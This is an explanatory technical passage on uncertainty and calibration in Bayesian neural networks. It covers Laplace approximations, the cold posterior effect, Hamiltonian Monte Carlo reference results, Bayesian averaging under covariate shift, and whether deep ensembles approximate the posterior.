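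Far from the training data, a ReLU network's logits grow in proportion to distance, so its confidence approaches 1, as Hein and colleagues proved. Kristiadi and colleagues show that uncertainty about the last layer's weights is enough to prevent this in a two-class network. Let $\phi$ be the vector of features that enters the last layer, and let that layer's weights have mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$. The mean logit is at most $\lVert\mu\rVert\,\lVert\phi\rVert$ in size. Its variance is at least $s^2\lVert\phi\rVert^2$, where $s^2$ is the smallest variance of the weights in any direction. The softened logit therefore satisfies

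$$\frac{|\mu\cdot\phi|}{\sqrt{1+\frac{\pi}{8}\,\phi^{\top}\Sigma\,\phi}} \;<\; \frac{\lVert\mu\rVert}{s\sqrt{\pi/8}}$$

The right side does not depend on the features, so the bound holds however large they grow. The bound can still be very high. If $\lVert\mu\rVert$ is 2, the bound on confidence is 0.83 when $s$ is 2 and 0.998 when $s$ is 0.5.

The proof covers only two classes. To test networks with more classes, the researchers multiplied random noise images by 2,000 and measured average confidence:

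| Training data | Ordinary | Temperature scaling | Last-layer Laplace | Kronecker Laplace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 100.0% | 100.0% | 99.9% | 55.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 98.7% | 98.4% | 17.4% | 61.8% |
| House numbers | 98.7% | 98.4% | 27.5% | 62.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | 99.5% | 99.4% | 5.9% | 37.1% |

Last-layer Laplace worked very well on three datasets but failed on handwritten digits, so being "a bit Bayesian", as the paper puts it, is not always enough in practice.

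Tuning also contributed to the success. Kristiadi and colleagues chose the prior variance so that the network would assign high probability to the correct labels of validation images and have low confidence on random noise. A wider prior lowers confidence on ordinary inputs too. Average confidence on the CIFAR-10 test set fell from 97.1% to 92.8% with last-layer Laplace and to 86.5% with the Kronecker version, which would make that network underconfident if its accuracy was higher than 86.5%. They fitted the temperature in the comparison without noise images, though no fixed temperature could limit confidence at every distance from the training data.

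In Clarté and colleagues' random-features model, the Laplace approximation always lowered confidence, which helped overconfident classifiers but made well-calibrated ones underconfident. A fuller Bayesian method, which averages over the whole posterior and chooses the prior's width from the training data, was almost perfectly calibrated. Temperature scaling came close, with a calibration error of around 0.1 percentage points at a predicted probability of 0.75, and required far less computation.

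### Cold posteriors

If approximations fall short only because they are crude, better ones should give better predictions. Wenzel, Roth and colleagues (2020), in *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?*, found evidence against this. They sampled weights from the tempered posterior

$$p_T(w \mid D) \;\propto\; \big(p(D \mid w)\,p(w)\big)^{1/T}$$

This $T$ changes the distribution over weights, whereas temperature scaling changes the logits. At $T = 1$ the distribution is the true posterior. Lowering $T$ to 0.1 weights every training example ten times as heavily and also sharpens the prior. As $T$ approaches zero, the distribution concentrates on the MAP solutions.

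For a ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, averaging over the true posterior gave worse accuracy and cross-entropy than a single ordinarily trained network. Temperatures below 0.1 greatly improved both, and also improved ECE and the Brier score. For a network that rated film reviews, the best temperatures were between about 0.01 and 0.2. The improvement from lowering the temperature is called the cold posterior effect. Earlier researchers had often made similar adjustments without emphasizing them, for example by setting $\lambda$ in variational inference to between 0.00001 and 0.5.

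Wenzel and colleagues first checked whether poor sampling caused the effect. Their sampler passed diagnostic tests and matched a more exact method on small networks with artificial data, where $T = 1$ was best, as theory requires. Changing the batch size did not remove the effect.

They found more reason to suspect the prior. When they drew weights from a standard Gaussian prior, a typical ResNet-20 put most of its probability on the same few classes for all the training images, which is a strange assumption to make before seeing any labels. Changing the prior's variance did not remove the effect, and it grew stronger in larger networks.

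A different explanation, which Aitchison proposed in 2020, is that the labels in benchmark datasets are stronger evidence than the model assumes, because the datasets' creators kept only images with clear labels. If three people label each image independently and only the images they agree on are kept, each remaining label provides about as much evidence as three ordinary ones, so counting it three times is reasonable.

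Data augmentation, such as training on random crops and reflections of each image, provides more evidence than the original images alone, but the standard formula for the posterior does not count this extra evidence. Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021), in *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, reran the code of Wenzel and colleagues without augmentation, and the effect disappeared. They conclude that the effect is largely an artifact of augmentation. Wenzel and colleagues had tried a similar test and thought some of the effect remained, although they called the result slightly inconclusive.

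Augmentation cannot explain the result on film reviews, because that network was trained without it. When Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues tested the same design, $T = 1$ gave the best accuracy and log-likelihood, and colder posteriors improved only ECE, and only slightly. They used a prior variance of 1/40 instead of 1 and a different sampler, and either change could explain the disagreement.

*Disentangling the Roles of Curation, Data-Augmentation and the Prior* (2021) compares several of these explanations, and *Cold Posteriors through PAC-Bayes* (2022) notes that the conditions that produce the effect have been hard to pinpoint. *Can a Confident Prior Replace a Cold Posterior?* (2024) cites later work that links the effect to underfitting. The explanations are compatible, since each describes a way the assumed model can overstate the uncertainty in the labels or the weights.

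### Sampling the posterior with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo

Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues used Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) to find out what a nearly exact posterior would predict, regardless of the compute required. HMC treats the weights as the position of a particle sliding over the loss surface. It gives the particle a random push, follows its path in small steps, and then accepts or rejects the end point. With enough repetitions, the samples follow the posterior distribution. Full-batch HMC computes every step from the whole training set, which avoids the noise of small batches.

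Each sample for CIFAR-10 took 70,248 steps. The full run used 512 specialized processors and as much computation as more than 60 million epochs of ordinary training. The researchers present it as a reference for judging cheaper methods, all with the same ResNet-20 design and no data augmentation:

| Method | Accuracy | Same prediction as HMC | Difference in probabilities from HMC | Accuracy on corrupted images |
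|---|---|---|---|---|
| HMC | 89.6% | 94.0% | 0.074 | 70.9% |
| One ordinary network | 83.4% | 85.5% | 0.190 | 71.0% |
| Ensemble of 50 networks | 88.5% | 91.5% | 0.115 | 77.0% |
| Variational inference | 86.5% | 88.8% | 0.136 | 75.4% |
| Langevin dynamics | 89.3% | 91.5% | 0.110 | 78.8% |

The difference in probabilities is half the sum of the absolute differences across classes, averaged over test images. The HMC row compares one HMC run with two others, so it shows how much HMC varies between runs. Langevin dynamics is a sampler that needs less computation than HMC and adds noise to gradient steps computed from small batches.

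HMC had the best accuracy and log-likelihood on ordinary test images, but the ensemble and variational inference were better calibrated. The single network was very overconfident, while all the other methods, including HMC, were slightly underconfident. A more accurate posterior therefore did not mean better calibration. This can happen because the calibration guarantee depends on having the right prior and model.

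The HMC results also show how averaging corrects overconfidence. For some images, the sampled networks alternated between giving the true class a probability near 1 and a probability near 0, so the average probability was not near 0 or 1.

HMC's gain in accuracy was measured without data augmentation, and excluding augmentation probably removes a large advantage of ordinary training. Wenzel and colleagues reached 92.2% with one ordinary ResNet-20 and data augmentation, compared with HMC's 89.6%, although the networks and training sets differed slightly.

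### Why Bayesian averaging can fail under covariate shift

HMC lost its lead on corrupted images. With the strongest pixelation, its accuracy was 44%, compared with 69% for a MAP solution. *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift* (Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues, 2021) attributes this failure to weights that the training data do not constrain.

In a common dataset of handwritten digits, the corner pixels are always black, with a value of zero. Any weight on such a pixel has no effect on the training loss, so its posterior is the same as its prior. A MAP solution sets the weight to zero because weight decay penalizes any other value, whereas a Bayesian average draws it at random from this posterior. If noise later brightens the corners, the random weights multiply nonzero values.

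Suppose 25 corner pixels change from 0 to 0.6 and each pixel's weight has a prior standard deviation of 1. In a linear classifier, this adds $25 \times 0.6^2 = 9$ to the variance of the logit. If the logit was 4 with no variance, the confidence falls from 0.98 to 0.87, while the MAP solution's confidence stays at 0.98. Both predict the same class. In a deep network, the random values pass through further nonlinear layers, where they can change the average prediction and make it wrong.

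The researchers prove that the problem also arises when some weighted sum of the inputs is constant in the training data, even if no single pixel is. For convolutional networks, the same applies to small patches of the image. Noise tends to break such regularities, while shifting or rotating an image usually preserves them. This matches their experiments, where Bayesian networks did worst on noise and comparatively well on rotations and similar changes. With one prior, a convolutional network trained on digits did no better than random guessing on images with added fog or brightness, while a deep ensemble stayed above 90% accuracy.

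A prior with little variance in directions where the training inputs hardly vary fixes much of this. It made the Bayesian networks competitive with deep ensembles on several shifts, though they still did worse than the MAP solution on images with altered contrast. Colder posteriors helped against noise but made little difference on average.

Methods that need less compute mostly avoid the problem because they stay close to a MAP solution. SWAG fits its Gaussian to the weights visited during ordinary training, and Monte Carlo dropout only modifies that training. Their good results under distribution shift, including in benchmarks such as Ovadia et al.'s, are therefore weak evidence that exact Bayesian inference would also do well.

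### Are deep ensembles approximately Bayesian?

Wilson and Izmailov argued in 2020 that deep ensembles are better understood as an approximation to the posterior predictive, although many researchers treat them as an alternative to Bayesian methods. Variational inference and the Laplace approximation usually describe one region of good solutions in detail, while an ensemble takes one point from each of several regions. If networks from different regions make more varied predictions than networks from the same region, the ensemble may approximate the posterior predictive better than those methods do.

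The comparison with HMC supports this view. The ensemble approximated HMC's probabilities more closely than variational inference did, and about as closely as Langevin dynamics, a standard Bayesian method.

But an ensemble does not converge to the posterior as it grows. If the loss had a single minimum, an ensemble of any size would give a confidence of 0.98 in the earlier example, where the exact average is 0.87. When there are several minima, how often training reaches each one depends on the starting weights and the optimizer, and this frequency need not match the minimum's posterior probability. The ensemble was also six points more accurate than HMC on corrupted images, which is further evidence that it does not closely match the posterior.

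Wilson and Izmailov also defend cold posteriors, arguing that a cold posterior can be the ordinary posterior of a model with a different likelihood. Wenzel and colleagues reject that argument. This dispute is separate from the one about ensembles, whose predictions can be close to the Bayesian average whether or not tempering has a Bayesian justification.

According to Roschewitz and colleagues, a 2023 study by Seligmann and colleagues found that ensembling improved robustness under distribution shift more than any single Bayesian method did. The work on covariate shift suggests this is because each ensemble member is close to a MAP solution, so directions that the training data never constrained have little effect on its predictions.
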